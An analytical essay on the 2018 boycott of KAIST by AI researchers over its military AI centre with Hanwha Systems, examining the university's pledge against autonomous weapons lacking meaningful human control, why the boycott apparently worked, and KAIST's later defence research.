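# The 2018 KAIST boycott as a precedent for activism by AI researchers

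## The KAIST–Hanwha centre and the boycott of April 2018

On 4 April 2018 more than fifty professors of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics announced a boycott of KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university. They objected to a military research centre that KAIST had opened in February with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They said they would end the boycott once KAIST's president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied within hours that KAIST would do no such research. Toby Walsh, the University of New South Wales professor who had organised the boycott, called it off on 9 April.

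AI researchers had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, but Hsu, in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, considered it new for them to target a single university and use future collaboration with it as a bargaining tool. Hsu also suggested that the boycott's apparent success could inspire later campaigns. Its value as a model depends on whether the pressure produced the president's pledge, whether the pledge changed any research, and whether the same method would work on another institution. Judging any of these requires knowing exactly what the researchers asked for and what they knew about the centre when they asked.

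### Background

KAIST, formerly the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a state-run university in Daejeon. Hanwha Systems is the defence electronics company of the Hanwha Group, one of South Korea's largest conglomerates, and makes products including fighter radar and command systems.

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Hsu noted that some sentry guns and missile defences can already track and fire on targets automatically, though armed forces use them defensively and typically leave the final decision to a person. Campaigners want to keep that decision with a person, and usually demand "meaningful human control". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, described this as control over identifying, selecting and engaging targets and over individual attacks.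 The phrase has no agreed legal definition, so a government or a university can accept it without settling how much a human operator has to do.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and a formal group of governmental experts took up the subject in November 2017. The CCW decides by consensus. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) quoted Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, who complained that a minority of states was blocking action that the vast majority was ready to take. South Korea had attended from the beginning. Its delegation said in 2015 that it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control", and a KAIST representative presented at the 2016 meeting, so the university was almost certainly familiar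 with the terms the boycotters used.

In July 2015, thousands of researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, in an open letter released at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. In August 2017, more than a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies signed a similar letter. Walsh organised both, according to Defence Connect, an Australian defence news site. The signatories were appealing to the UN and to governments at large, and did not commit to giving anything up themselves.

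### The centre and its four projects

The Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence opened at KAIST on 20 February 2018. According to KAIST's announcement, the centre's goal was to "contribute to research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence". New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons*, citing KAIST, listed four initial projects: AI to support command and decision-making, "composite navigation algorithms for mega-scale unmanned undersea vehicles", smart aircraft training systems, and smart object tracking and recognition.

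The report that set off the protest appeared later that month in the Korea Times, an English-language newspaper. Jun's *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* reported that the partners would develop AI technologies for military weapons, "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part, and Hanwha would send its own as the subjects required. A Hanwha official listed the four projects in plainer words than KAIST had used: a command system, a navigation algorithm for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and an object-tracking technique. The official wanted all four finished by the end of the year.

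Between the opening and the list, Jun explained that AI arms "would search for and eliminate targets without human control". Examples would include AI-equipped unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, and a missile that controls its own speed and altitude. The passage does not refer to KAIST or Hanwha. But it comes straight after a description of the centre, under a headline about AI weapons, and many people took it for an account of what the centre was going to build.

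### Inquiries in March

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots approached the government first. On 5 March its coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, and copied the letter to Shin. Wareham quoted from KAIST's own list of projects and asked for clarification about the weaponisation of these systems and the reports that the centre intended to develop fully autonomous weapons. She also pressed the minister to address the issue at the April session in Geneva, and suggested that South Korea legislate against developing such weapons.

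Walsh wrote to KAIST's president as an individual. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who later signed the boycott letter, told Hsu that as far as he knew, neither Walsh nor the Campaign received a reply. Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed the boycott and asked colleagues to sign. Russell also wrote privately to a former KAIST president, Steve Kang, who apparently had not known about the contract because the university and Hanwha had concluded it after his term. Walsh likewise recalled in TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* that the researchers had first sought assurances in private, more than a month before the boycott ended.

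### The open letter

The researchers released their letter on Wednesday 4 April, five days before the next round of talks in Geneva. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they declared that they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until the president gave assurances that "the Center will not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They said they had already asked for these assurances but had not received them. During the boycott they would not, for example, visit KAIST, invite visitors from KAIST, or work on any research project involving KAIST.

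The demand was much narrower than the sanction. It concerned one centre and one class of weapon, and one man could satisfy it with a statement. The signatories did not ask KAIST to close the centre, break with Hanwha, give up military research or let anyone inspect the work. They urged the university to turn to uses of AI that improve human lives, but did not make this a condition. The boycott, however, affected everyone at KAIST, including people who had nothing to do with the centre. Crowder (2018) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over a single laboratory. Crowder partly agreed, but added that perhaps only extreme actions had a chance, since the UN talks were likely to accomplish little.

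In remarks published by Defence Connect, Walsh said he hoped that, beyond having the condition met, the boycott would add urgency to the Geneva talks. He also warned that any other university planning such a lab "needs to think again".

The published list names 57 professors from 30 countries and territories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Jürgen Schmidhuber, Zoubin Ghahramani and Bernhard Schölkopf; and long-standing critics of autonomous weapons such as Russell and Noel Sharkey. Canada, Italy, Britain and the United States each had four signatories, while China and Japan each had one.

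Reports differ on how many researchers joined the boycott. *Artificial intelligence researchers boycott South Korean university* (Cuthbertson, 2018) also gives 57, while the researchers' closing statement gives 56, most likely because it leaves out Walsh.

None of the 57 signatories was based in South Korea. KAIST alone had 60 professors working in AI, according to the letter, but the list of signatories doesn't show what any of them thought of the centre. The pressure came from people abroad who could refuse visits and collaboration but had no vote, post or contract at the university.

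### What the researchers had to go on

The open letter's account of the centre depends on a single sentence by Jun, which the signatories repeated almost word for word. They wrote that "it has been reported" that the centre's goals were to develop AI technologies for military weapons and to join the competition in autonomous arms. They left out the four projects, which Jun had listed in the same article.

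The charge against KAIST had grown by the time the boycott ended. The closing press release, which Conn reproduced, described KAIST as joining the global competition by developing weapons that would find and eliminate targets without human control. Jun had written that about AI arms in general. Journalists made similar mistakes. Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, reported that, according to local news, the project would create software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of 2018. This combines Jun's general examples with the deadline Hanwha had set for the four actual projects.

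Walsh also said he had been told that the centre had four autonomous weapons projects under way, one of them a submarine, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018). The article does not name his source. The number and the submarine match the projects that KAIST had announced in February, so he was probably describing those and not a separate, secret programme. If so, the two sides agreed on what the centre was doing but disagreed on whether to call the projects autonomous weapons. An aviation training system is hard to describe that way, but engineers could build object tracking or a command and decision system into a weapon that picks its own targets or into one that leaves the choice to a person. The project titles do not show which was intended.

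Still, a careless reading of a newspaper is too simple an explanation for the whole affair. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, a later Korea Times article by Park, reported that the partners had themselves announced in a February press release that they were joining the competition to develop autonomous arms. Hanwha Systems' chief executive, Chang Si-kweon, had spoken at the time of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". If Park was right about the release, the phrase that most alarmed the researchers came from KAIST and Hanwha. The passages that the Campaign and New Atlas took from KAIST's announcement are much blander, though they may come from a different text. On balance, the researchers had good reason to put the question to KAIST, but little evidence for how they described the centre in their closing statement.

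The boycott's documents were also imprecise about which Hanwha company made weapons. According to the background notes to the open letter, the Hanwha group was involved in producing cluster munitions, which are banned under an international convention but not in South Korea, which has not joined it. The notes also state that Norway had excluded Hanwha from its pension fund on ethical grounds. The closing press release named Hanwha Systems itself as the maker of the munitions and of an autonomous sentry gun, the SGR-A1.

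A Hanwha Systems spokesman had already denied the first of these charges, telling the Korea Times that the munitions came from Hanwha Corporation, the group's holding company. That is a fair answer to the press release but not to the original note, which concerned the group. Similarly, Samsung Techwin, now Hanwha Aerospace, developed the sentry gun with Korea University. The Engineer quoted Walsh as objecting to a top university working with "such a controversial industry partner", and it may not matter much to that objection which Hanwha company made which weapon. None of this is evidence about whether the joint centre was developing autonomous weapons.

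### The pledge and the end of the boycott

KAIST had gone a month without replying. *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (Times Higher Education, 2018) reports that the researchers had scheduled their letter for 4 April and that the university rejected the accusation after the magazine contacted it. The magazine's first story, on 4 April, already included Shin's answer. South Korean newspapers carried his public statement on 5 April, which is presumably why some accounts say KAIST responded within hours, while Walsh says it responded the next day.

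Shin was "saddened" by the boycott. He wrote that KAIST had no plans to work on "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots", that the centre did not intend to develop them either, and that its research activities did "not target individual attacks". He then promised, as the researchers had asked, that KAIST would not conduct "research activities counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The last six words match the open letter's condition exactly, but Shin applied them to the whole university, while the letter had mentioned only the centre. He also worded his statements as reaffirmations, which implies that nothing at KAIST had to change.

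Shin described the centre's work selectively. He said it would develop algorithms for efficient logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, and that KAIST would educate the researchers and provide consultation. He left out object tracking and, unless "logistics" covers it, the command system. But KAIST named all four areas, including command and control and the tracking and recognition of objects, in a Reuters report that NDTV carried.

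KAIST also emailed its position to the signatories, and some wrote back to thank the university for clearing up the allegations, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott*. But on the same Thursday, Park reported, KAIST announced that it would continue to cooperate with Hanwha Systems and would not stop its defence research. It also removed the news of the centre's opening ceremony from its website, for reasons that Park could not establish.

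Walsh called the reply a success but wanted to consult the other signatories before ending the boycott. He told Reuters that KAIST had made "two significant concessions" by agreeing not to develop autonomous weapons and to ensure meaningful human control. He was still concerned about the submarine, because he did not see how anyone could keep meaningful control over an unmanned vessel that was underwater and unable to communicate.

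The consultation ended on Monday 9 April, and the signatories then rescinded the boycott and said they would again visit KAIST, host its researchers and collaborate with them. KAIST also publicised the withdrawal, as Sohn reported in *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST*. In Defence Connect's *AI and robotics researchers drop university boycott*, Walsh was pleased that the university had agreed to ensure meaningful human control "of any AI-based weapon that will be developed". This wording leaves room for KAIST to work on weapons so long as people control them. His remarks there don't answer his own question about the submarine. Also on 9 April, delegates from more than 120 countries began their talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

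## The boycott as a conditional threat, and why KAIST answered quickly

In a conditional boycott, the organisers refuse to cooperate until a demand is met, and they announce the refusal and the demand together. The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* states both in one sentence, joined by the words "until such time as". Shin therefore knew what KAIST stood to lose by staying silent and what he had to do to end the boycott.

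Other forms of protest lack one part or the other. People who sign a petition make a demand but withhold nothing, as with the thousands who called for a ban in 2015. Strikers withhold their labour, but they risk their wages and perhaps their jobs, whereas the KAIST signatories did not work for KAIST and risked very little. An open-ended academic boycott looks more similar, since the boycotters also refuse visits and joint research. But if they are protesting against a government and cut off every university in the country, no rector can satisfy them, so each has little reason to act, though the boycott might still shame or isolate the state.

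The signatories wrote as if the boycott had already begun, while Times Higher Education described it as "threatened". The magazine's description better explains Shin's reply, because he replied before anyone had time to withdraw from a project.

### What the researchers had in their favour

Walsh had inquired privately in March, which gave the university a chance to answer without embarrassment. The university did not do so, and it could hardly complain that the boycott came without warning.

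The choice of target also mattered, because Shin's silence would have been conspicuous, whereas an appeal to the UN is addressed to so many governments that none of them has to reply. He could also meet the demand on his own authority, and did so within a day. Because there was only one demand, he had some reason to believe that the researchers would stop once he met it. If he had expected a second letter about Hanwha or the submarine, he would have gained less by meeting the first.

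A university's reputation depends in good part on the opinion of people like Hinton and Bengio, and KAIST had a strong reputation to protect. The letter's background notes listed it as 46th in the QS world rankings, and Times Higher Education, which ranked it 95th, quoted Walsh calling it "the MIT of Korea". A government weapons laboratory that publishes little and invites no visitors would have had less to fear from a boycott by the same people.

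The letter also came out just before the UN talks. Since KAIST is state-run, South Korea's diplomats could expect awkward questions about it in Geneva. Whether anyone in the government pressured Shin is unknown.

Finally, the threat was believable because the signatories had made it publicly under their own names, and carrying it out would mostly have meant declining invitations. Their view also seems to have been common in the field. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a later survey of machine-learning researchers, found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to do such work. People do not always do what they say in surveys, but declining an invitation to KAIST is much easier than resigning.

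### A model of the decision

A target that acts in its own interest should concede when

C < p × L + R

where C is the cost of conceding, p is the chance that the researchers carry out the boycott, L is the value of the collaboration the target would then lose, and R is the harm to its reputation if it refuses. Only L is multiplied by p, since the bad publicity starts with the announcement and doesn't depend on whether anyone later cancels a visit. R should include only the harm that conceding would prevent. Embarrassment that the target has already suffered gives it no reason to give in.

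Suppose two targets face the same boycott. The first has no plans that conflict with the demand, while the second would have to cancel a contract worth 40. Each would lose 1 by making a public statement. These numbers are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | Gives up nothing | Gives up a valued contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of conceding (C) | 1 | 41 |
| Chance the boycott is carried out (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
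| Collaboration lost (L) | 10 | 10 |
| Harm to reputation (R) | 6 | 6 |
| p × L + R | 11 | 11 |
| Decision | Concedes | Refuses |

The first target would concede even if it were sure the researchers were bluffing, because the harm to its reputation alone (6) outweighs the burden of issuing a statement (1). The second would refuse even a threat it fully believed, since p × L + R would then rise only to 16. To make it concede at the original odds, the researchers would have to threaten to withdraw collaboration worth more than 70, or do more than 36 of harm to its reputation. A boycott with the same signatories and press coverage could therefore succeed immediately against the first target and fail completely against the second.

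KAIST was much closer to the first. It kept the centre, the partnership with Hanwha and its defence research. Park reported that in March it had also signed a memorandum with the South Korean army on advanced combat development systems, and the researchers did not ask it to give that up either. Russell told Hsu that "short of repudiating the contract itself", which would have put KAIST in the second column, "this was the best we could hope for".

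Still, making a public promise probably had a small downside for KAIST. It could limit what Hanwha might later ask the centre to do, and critics could quote it back at the university.

### Did KAIST have anything to give up?

The rival explanation of Shin's reply is that KAIST had never planned to build such weapons and only needed to say so. On this view, the boycott corrected a misunderstanding. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a review of campaigns by AI researchers, does not argue for this explanation but is consistent with it. It says KAIST "soon clarified" that it would not work on lethal autonomous weapons. The word "clarified" suggests that others had misread KAIST's plans, not that the boycott had forced KAIST to change them.

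A good deal of evidence supports this. The misunderstanding would have started with Jun's description of AI arms in general, since none of the four announced projects had to involve such weapons. Shin also worded his promise as a reaffirmation.

On the other side, Park described a February press release about autonomous arms, and KAIST took its page about the opening ceremony off its website. Neither proves much, because companies boast in press releases, and a university under attack might take down a boastful page whether or not it was accurate.

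KAIST's month of silence is harder to explain. If it needed only to state the truth, it could easily have done so in March. Perhaps the president's office didn't take a letter from a foreign professor seriously, or nobody wanted to discuss a defence contract with outsiders. But in either case, KAIST had to be pushed into answering. The pressure probably made KAIST reply publicly and promptly, while its existing plans made the reply easy to give.

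That makes the pledge weak evidence of what AI researchers can achieve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer initially thinks it 50% likely that the researchers are powerful enough to make a university abandon a weapons project it wants, and 80% likely that KAIST had no such project. A university without such a project pledges quickly 90% of the time, whether or not the researchers are powerful. A university with one pledges quickly 50% of the time if they are powerful and 10% of the time if they are not.

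The probability of a fast pledge is then

- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if the researchers are powerful
- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if they are not.

After a fast pledge, the observer should raise the probability that the researchers are powerful from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.74), or about 53%. If the observer had been certain that KAIST had a project to abandon, the same pledge would have raised it to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. Someone more suspicious of KAIST, who started with a 50% probability that it had a project, would end up at 58%.

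The observer learns more about KAIST than about the researchers. The probability that KAIST had no project rises from 80% to 92%, because a university with no project to give up is more likely to answer quickly. This assumes that universities rarely make promises they don't intend to keep. If a university with a project can pledge just as quickly and then continue the work, a quick pledge is poor evidence that it had no project.

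### Publicity or lost collaboration?

In a statement that New Atlas published, Walsh called the boycott "an overnight success" which showed "the power of the scientific community when we choose to speak out". He contrasted KAIST's month of silence before the boycott was announced with its public reply a day later.

This is decent evidence that going public made a difference, but it doesn't show which part of going public mattered. The private letters had no publicity and, as far as is known, contained no threat. In April the researchers added both at once, only days before the UN meeting. The first inquiry known to have got an answer came from a journalist at Times Higher Education, although the journalist was asking about a boycott.

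A threat can work without being carried out, so the threat to collaboration could have mattered even though KAIST had not yet lost any. Its force depended on how much KAIST expected to lose, which is hard to judge from the letter because it mentions no joint project with KAIST and no planned visit. Fifty-seven professors are a small part of the world's AI researchers, and some of them may never have worked with KAIST, in which case it would have lost nothing from their boycott. More researchers might have joined later, though.

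KAIST did pay attention to the signatories. Shin wrote to them as well as to the press, and a KAIST spokesman told Park that Walsh had replied but had "yet to confirm whether he will stop the boycott". The university evidently wanted the boycott to end, but the press coverage would also have given it a reason to want this, and it publicised the withdrawal when it came.

KAIST probably answered quickly mainly because of the publicity the boycott attracted. Professors who cut off a famous university get more press coverage than professors who only criticize a laboratory. If publicity was the main reason, the threat to stop collaborating could have been essential to the campaign even if KAIST cared little about losing the collaborations. Nobody threatened the boycott privately first, so the effect of the threat can't be separated from the effect of the publicity.

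Bengio seems to have valued the publicity for its own sake. He told Hsu that boycotts were worth doing even if they did not always work, and that their most important side effect was educating people, governments and organisations about the moral aspects of AI.

### Research on corporate boycotts

There is little evidence about boycotts of universities by researchers, but Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, has studied boycotts of American companies. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) analysed boycotts that major national newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined.

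Sources differ on how often boycotted companies conceded, but both indicate that most did not. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes a summary by Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management, which gives 53 of 144 firms, or 37%. Scholars Strategy Network's *Brayden King*, a profile of the researcher, gives 25% for the same study. The true rate for all boycotts is presumably lower, because the sample excludes those that no national newspaper covered.

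*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examined how 133 boycotts from the same period hurt their 189 corporate targets. King compared each company's share price over two days with what its past performance would predict, and counted the further newspaper articles that appeared before any concession, for up to six months. Announcing a boycott reduced the share price by slightly under half a percent on average. Later coverage did more damage as it accumulated. Each earlier article was associated with a further fall of about 0.7% when the boycott was next in the news.

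Some of the results apply to KAIST. Support from a celebrity or other public figure multiplied later coverage by 3.9. Companies near the top of *Fortune* magazine's list of admired firms received 4.4 times as much coverage as unranked ones. Boycotts with several targets were less likely to win concessions, which supports the decision to single out one university. Informal groups like the KAIST signatories attracted much less coverage than established organisations, though the signatories' fame may have made up for this.

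King also tested what predicted a concession. A fall in the share price seemed to help, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once King controlled for the number of newspaper reports. Whether the coverage was favourable to the company made no difference. In 2017 King said in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that media attention was the best predictor of success, ahead of the number of people who signed a petition or stopped buying. This fits the view that KAIST responded because of the publicity.

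However, KAIST fits King's findings only loosely. King's companies mostly came under pressure as articles accumulated, whereas KAIST gave in as the first ones appeared. It may have feared coverage that it never received. It behaved more like a company following King's advice in the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), which told firms with high reputations that "you are better off conceding early". By 2017 King had become less sure of this advice and suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out", because so many boycotts were competing for attention.

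The definition of success is also a problem. King recorded a concession if a company "publicly acknowledged boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands". KAIST would qualify just by making its promise, whether it gave up a project or never had one. Some of the companies agreed to things that outsiders could check. When a Hispanic media organisation boycotted Disney in 1997 over its record of hiring Latino executives, Disney eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to top positions. Shin's promise was harder to check because it concerned research that KAIST had never publicly said it was doing.

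Companies can also respond to a boycott without conceding anything. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts and the "prosocial claims" that targets made afterwards, which are statements of commitment to socially accepted norms and activities. They argue that companies use such claims to dilute bad publicity, and that firms with a good reputation to protect are the most likely to make them. Shin's statement contained several, including that KAIST valued human rights and ethical standards "to a very high degree" and, in the version The Korea Herald printed, that it had "strived to conduct research for better serving the world". The statement also gave the specific assurance the researchers had asked for, so it was more than public relations, but a university that wanted only to end the bad press might well have written the same thing.

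None of these studies is about universities. KAIST has no share price, and the people boycotting it were colleagues in the same field, whose cooperation it could not easily replace, so the threat of withdrawal may be more serious than in a consumer boycott. Danye Wang of the University of Iowa used store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020 to study how shoppers respond to campaigns against retailers. According to the Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, such campaigns rarely succeed, and shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power over a company. Researchers who collaborate with a university are more like its suppliers than its customers. If this is right, L could matter more for a university than King's results suggest, at least where the boycotters work with the target.

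### Arkin's objection and Russell's reasons

Ronald Arkin objected to boycotting a whole university over one laboratory, but that breadth gave the threat much of its force. Crowder took Arkin's remark from Matthew Hutson's report in *Science*. The boycott covered chemists and medical researchers who had no say in the matter and may never have heard of the centre.

A boycott of the centre alone would have been fairer but probably useless. The centre's members were working on defence projects with an arms company and probably had few joint projects with foreign critics of autonomous weapons, so L in the model would have been close to zero. By extending the boycott to everyone at KAIST, the researchers gave the rest of the university a reason to complain to the president, who could end it. The method works by putting pressure on people who have done nothing wrong, which is a real drawback even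 when the cause is good.

Russell told Hsu that he normally had "misgivings" about boycotts, but considered this one "appropriate" because AI researchers had already publicly shown broad agreement against lethal autonomous weapons. He compared their responsibility to that of doctors, who have a strict policy against taking part in executions, and rejected the view that scientists should leave politics to politicians.

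This is a good reason for researchers to act on the norm, but it doesn't answer Arkin. Doctors who refuse to take part in executions don't normally refuse to work with everyone at a hospital because one doctor there takes part. A better defence is that the condition was easy to meet. Shin could release everyone at KAIST from the boycott with a single statement, and he did so before any of them is known to have been harmed. But this defence depends on his having agreed. If he had refused, the boycott would have harmed uninvolved staff for as long as he and the signatories held out.

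Russell's argument from consensus also applies only to a narrow range of cases. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found that only 6% of the researchers strongly opposed others working on military logistics, while 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. If the signatories had demanded that KAIST give up all defence research, they could not have claimed to speak for their field.

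## What the pledge ruled out, and what KAIST did afterwards

Shin made his pledge in a few sentences of his April 2018 statements, and some are much stronger than others. He never agreed to give up defence research, and the signatories had not asked him to.

In two sentences that Conn reproduced, Shin wrote only that neither KAIST nor the joint centre intended to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Both sentences would have been true when he wrote them even if KAIST had changed its plans a year later. His only commitment about the future was that the university "will not conduct" research counter to human dignity, including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

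### The terms of the promise

The pledge clearly excludes a project to build a weapon that chooses and attacks targets without human control. It covers research as well as production, and it applies to KAIST laboratories with no connection to Hanwha as much as to the joint centre.

The pledge still allows KAIST to do research for the armed forces, work with arms companies and even develop AI weapons, so long as people control them. Jun (2018) wrote in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* that the boycotters had wanted an assurance about "the weapons systems it develops with the defense firm", which implies that KAIST would develop some. Walsh did not object to all military AI either. He told Times Higher Education that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot", but he opposed letting a machine decide who lives or dies.

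Shin did not define "meaningful human control." If a system picks a target and fires unless an operator objects within three seconds, an engineer might call that control because a person could stop any attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots presumably would not, since it wants people to control the selection of targets as well as each attack. KAIST had to judge such cases itself. "Counter to human dignity" is even vaguer, and might cover mass surveillance or only the example Shin gave.

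Shin also gave outsiders no way to check that KAIST was keeping its promise, though the researchers had asked only for assurances. He did not offer inspections of the centre or reports on its projects. If KAIST broke the promise, the only penalty would be another boycott, and the researchers would have to learn of the breach before they could organise one.

### How a permitted project could end up in a weapon

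The promise is easiest to apply to a complete weapon, but KAIST had announced work on software that could go into many different machines.

An object tracker finds objects in images from a camera or another sensor, labels each one ("vehicle", for example) and follows it from frame to frame. An operator who sees the resulting list of objects and positions on a screen can use it to guard a border, search for survivors or choose a target, and KAIST could develop all of this without breaking its pledge. Hanwha or a later customer could then connect the unchanged tracker to a gun and add a rule to fire at anything it labels a tank with more than 90% confidence. The rule that removes the human decision may be only a few lines long, and the company that wrote it would have made no such pledge.

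Navigation software for an unmanned submarine raises a similar problem. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the vessel has to estimate its position, avoid obstacles and change its route without help. KAIST could develop and test the software on a vessel that maps the seabed, and a navy could later install it on one that carries torpedoes and add a separate program to recognise ships. The crew ashore could not approve each attack while the submarine was out of contact, which was Walsh's worry in April. They could approve a type of target and a patrol area before it left, but Shin did not say whether this would be enough control. Requiring the submarine to surface so that the crew could approve each attack would keep a person in charge, but it might reveal the submarine's position, so the navy would be tempted to drop the requirement.

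Campaigners knew about this problem. Stop Killer Robots' *Conflicted Intelligence*, a summary of research by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, mentions the concern that without proper university policies, technologies "not intended for battlefield use" may end up in weapons. Before the boycott ended, Walsh had told Times Higher Education that "there's no program that can't be hacked" and that bad actors would remove any safeguards researchers put in. He was arguing against the idea that programmers could make autonomous weapons behave ethically, but his point also applies to software that waits for an operator's approval, since whoever owns the weapon later can delete that step.

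A university can reduce the risk by restricting what its partners may do with the results. Shin announced no such restriction on Hanwha, so KAIST could have kept its promise to the letter and still contributed to the kind of weapon the signatories feared.

### Russell's judgment, and who kept watch

KAIST kept its partnership with Hanwha Systems. After the researchers announced the boycott, it tried to present the company, which supplies guided weapons, as a mere "IT firm", according to Park. Sharkey said the signatories would have to discuss KAIST's relationship with Hanwha before lifting the boycott, the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported. The partnership was still in place when the signatories lifted the boycott.

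Russell considered this the best outcome short of KAIST cancelling the contract. He told Hsu that many of the signatories wanted to monitor KAIST's work "to see if the President's declaration has meaning". Bengio was satisfied with the response for now.

Russell was right that the researchers got what they had asked for, but he may have been too pessimistic about what else was possible. KAIST could have kept the contract and published a yearly list of the centre's projects, or let an outside academic question the centre's director. Defence secrecy would have limited both, and Shin might have refused. Still, the signatories were in the best position to ask for such measures before 9 April, while KAIST was waiting for them to end the boycott, and afterwards they had to keep watch themselves.

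Hardly anyone seems to have publicly checked whether KAIST kept its pledge. Walsh spoke at a public forum on AI ethics at KAIST on 21 June 2018, about ten weeks after he called off the boycott. UnBias (2018), a British research project on algorithmic bias, noted that Korean journalists came to follow up on the boycott. KAIST deserves some credit for inviting its best-known critic so soon, but his talk did not amount to an inspection. Walsh's own web page on the open letter has a note that the boycott ended but nothing about later checks.

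The closest thing to outside scrutiny was PAX's *Conflicted intelligence* (2020), which looked at universities and lethal autonomous weapons. Its stated aim was to inform debate "with illustrations", which is much less than an audit of one university. Some signatories may have made private inquiries or heard about the work from colleagues in Daejeon, but none appears to have published a follow-up.

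Jun reported that by June 2018 KAIST had set up a subcommittee under its AI institute to study ethical questions raised by AI. Jun does not mention any power to review or stop projects. A PAX booklet (2021) adds that KAIST adopted a policy that "AI in any events should not injure people".

Taken literally, this policy is far stricter than the pledge. It would rule out an AI weapon that injures people even if an officer approved every shot. KAIST's later work with the armed forces suggests that it reads the policy less literally, or that it doesn't hold itself responsible for what others do with its research. PAX does not describe a procedure for applying the policy, so it is hard to tell whether the policy has ever affected a project.

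### Defence research at KAIST after the boycott

The boycott concerned one centre, but KAIST was building up its defence research with several partners. *History of Institute for Security Convergence*, a chronology of the university's defence institute, dates KAIST's agreement with Hanwha Systems to 18 October 2017. KAIST agreed to set up another centre with the ammunition maker Poongsan that November, and one with the missile maker LIG Nex1 on 20 February 2018, the day the joint centre with Hanwha opened. The open letter mentions neither Poongsan nor LIG Nex1.

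This growth continued after April 2018. KAIST had reached an agreement with the army in March, and it signed one with the navy on 23 May, about six weeks after the boycott ended. The Army AI Cooperation Center opened in March 2019. In April 2020 KAIST turned its defence institute from a temporary body into a regular part of the university.

In 2019 KAIST was also chosen to host the Future Defense Artificial Intelligence Research Center, a seven-year project to lay the groundwork for core defence technologies and attract researchers to the field. KAIST's electrical engineers announced the selection together with a laboratory for swarms of unmanned vehicles, which had a budget of 3.6 billion won (roughly $3 million) over six years. The chronology dates the laboratory to February 2021.

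The laboratory might worry campaigners more than most of these projects, because one operator cannot easily direct every vehicle in a large group. But a swarm can also search for survivors or carry supplies, and the announcement does not mention weapons. On the defence institute's website, KAIST also lists research on tracking objects in space and on autonomous unmanned robots, and a short course that applies marine robot control to naval scenarios. Tracking and unmanned vessels were among the subjects that alarmed the boycotters in 2018.

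KAIST's ties with the Hanwha Group grew too. In August 2020 Hanwha Systems signed an agreement with KAIST's Graduate School of AI, covering joint research on the company's AI platform and preferential treatment for students seeking internships and jobs. Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* quotes the school's dean, who expected the company to contribute to its research programmes. A space research centre with Hanwha followed in May 2021.

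In July 2023 Hanwha Aerospace, the company behind the SGR-A1 sentry gun, opened an "Autonomy Hub" at KAIST. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*, the hub aims to help military unmanned vehicles find their way across rough ground without prior information. Shin had openly named navigation as part of the joint centre's work too. By the time the hub opened, KAIST's president was Lee Kwang-hyung. Shin had made his promise in KAIST's name but had not arranged for his successors to renew it, and it is unclear whether Lee ever did.

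KAIST's leaders also attended the opening of a centre for AI in electronic warfare that Korea Aerospace Industries set up with Hanwha Systems and another company. Chen's *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center* reports that the centre is on the KAIST campus.

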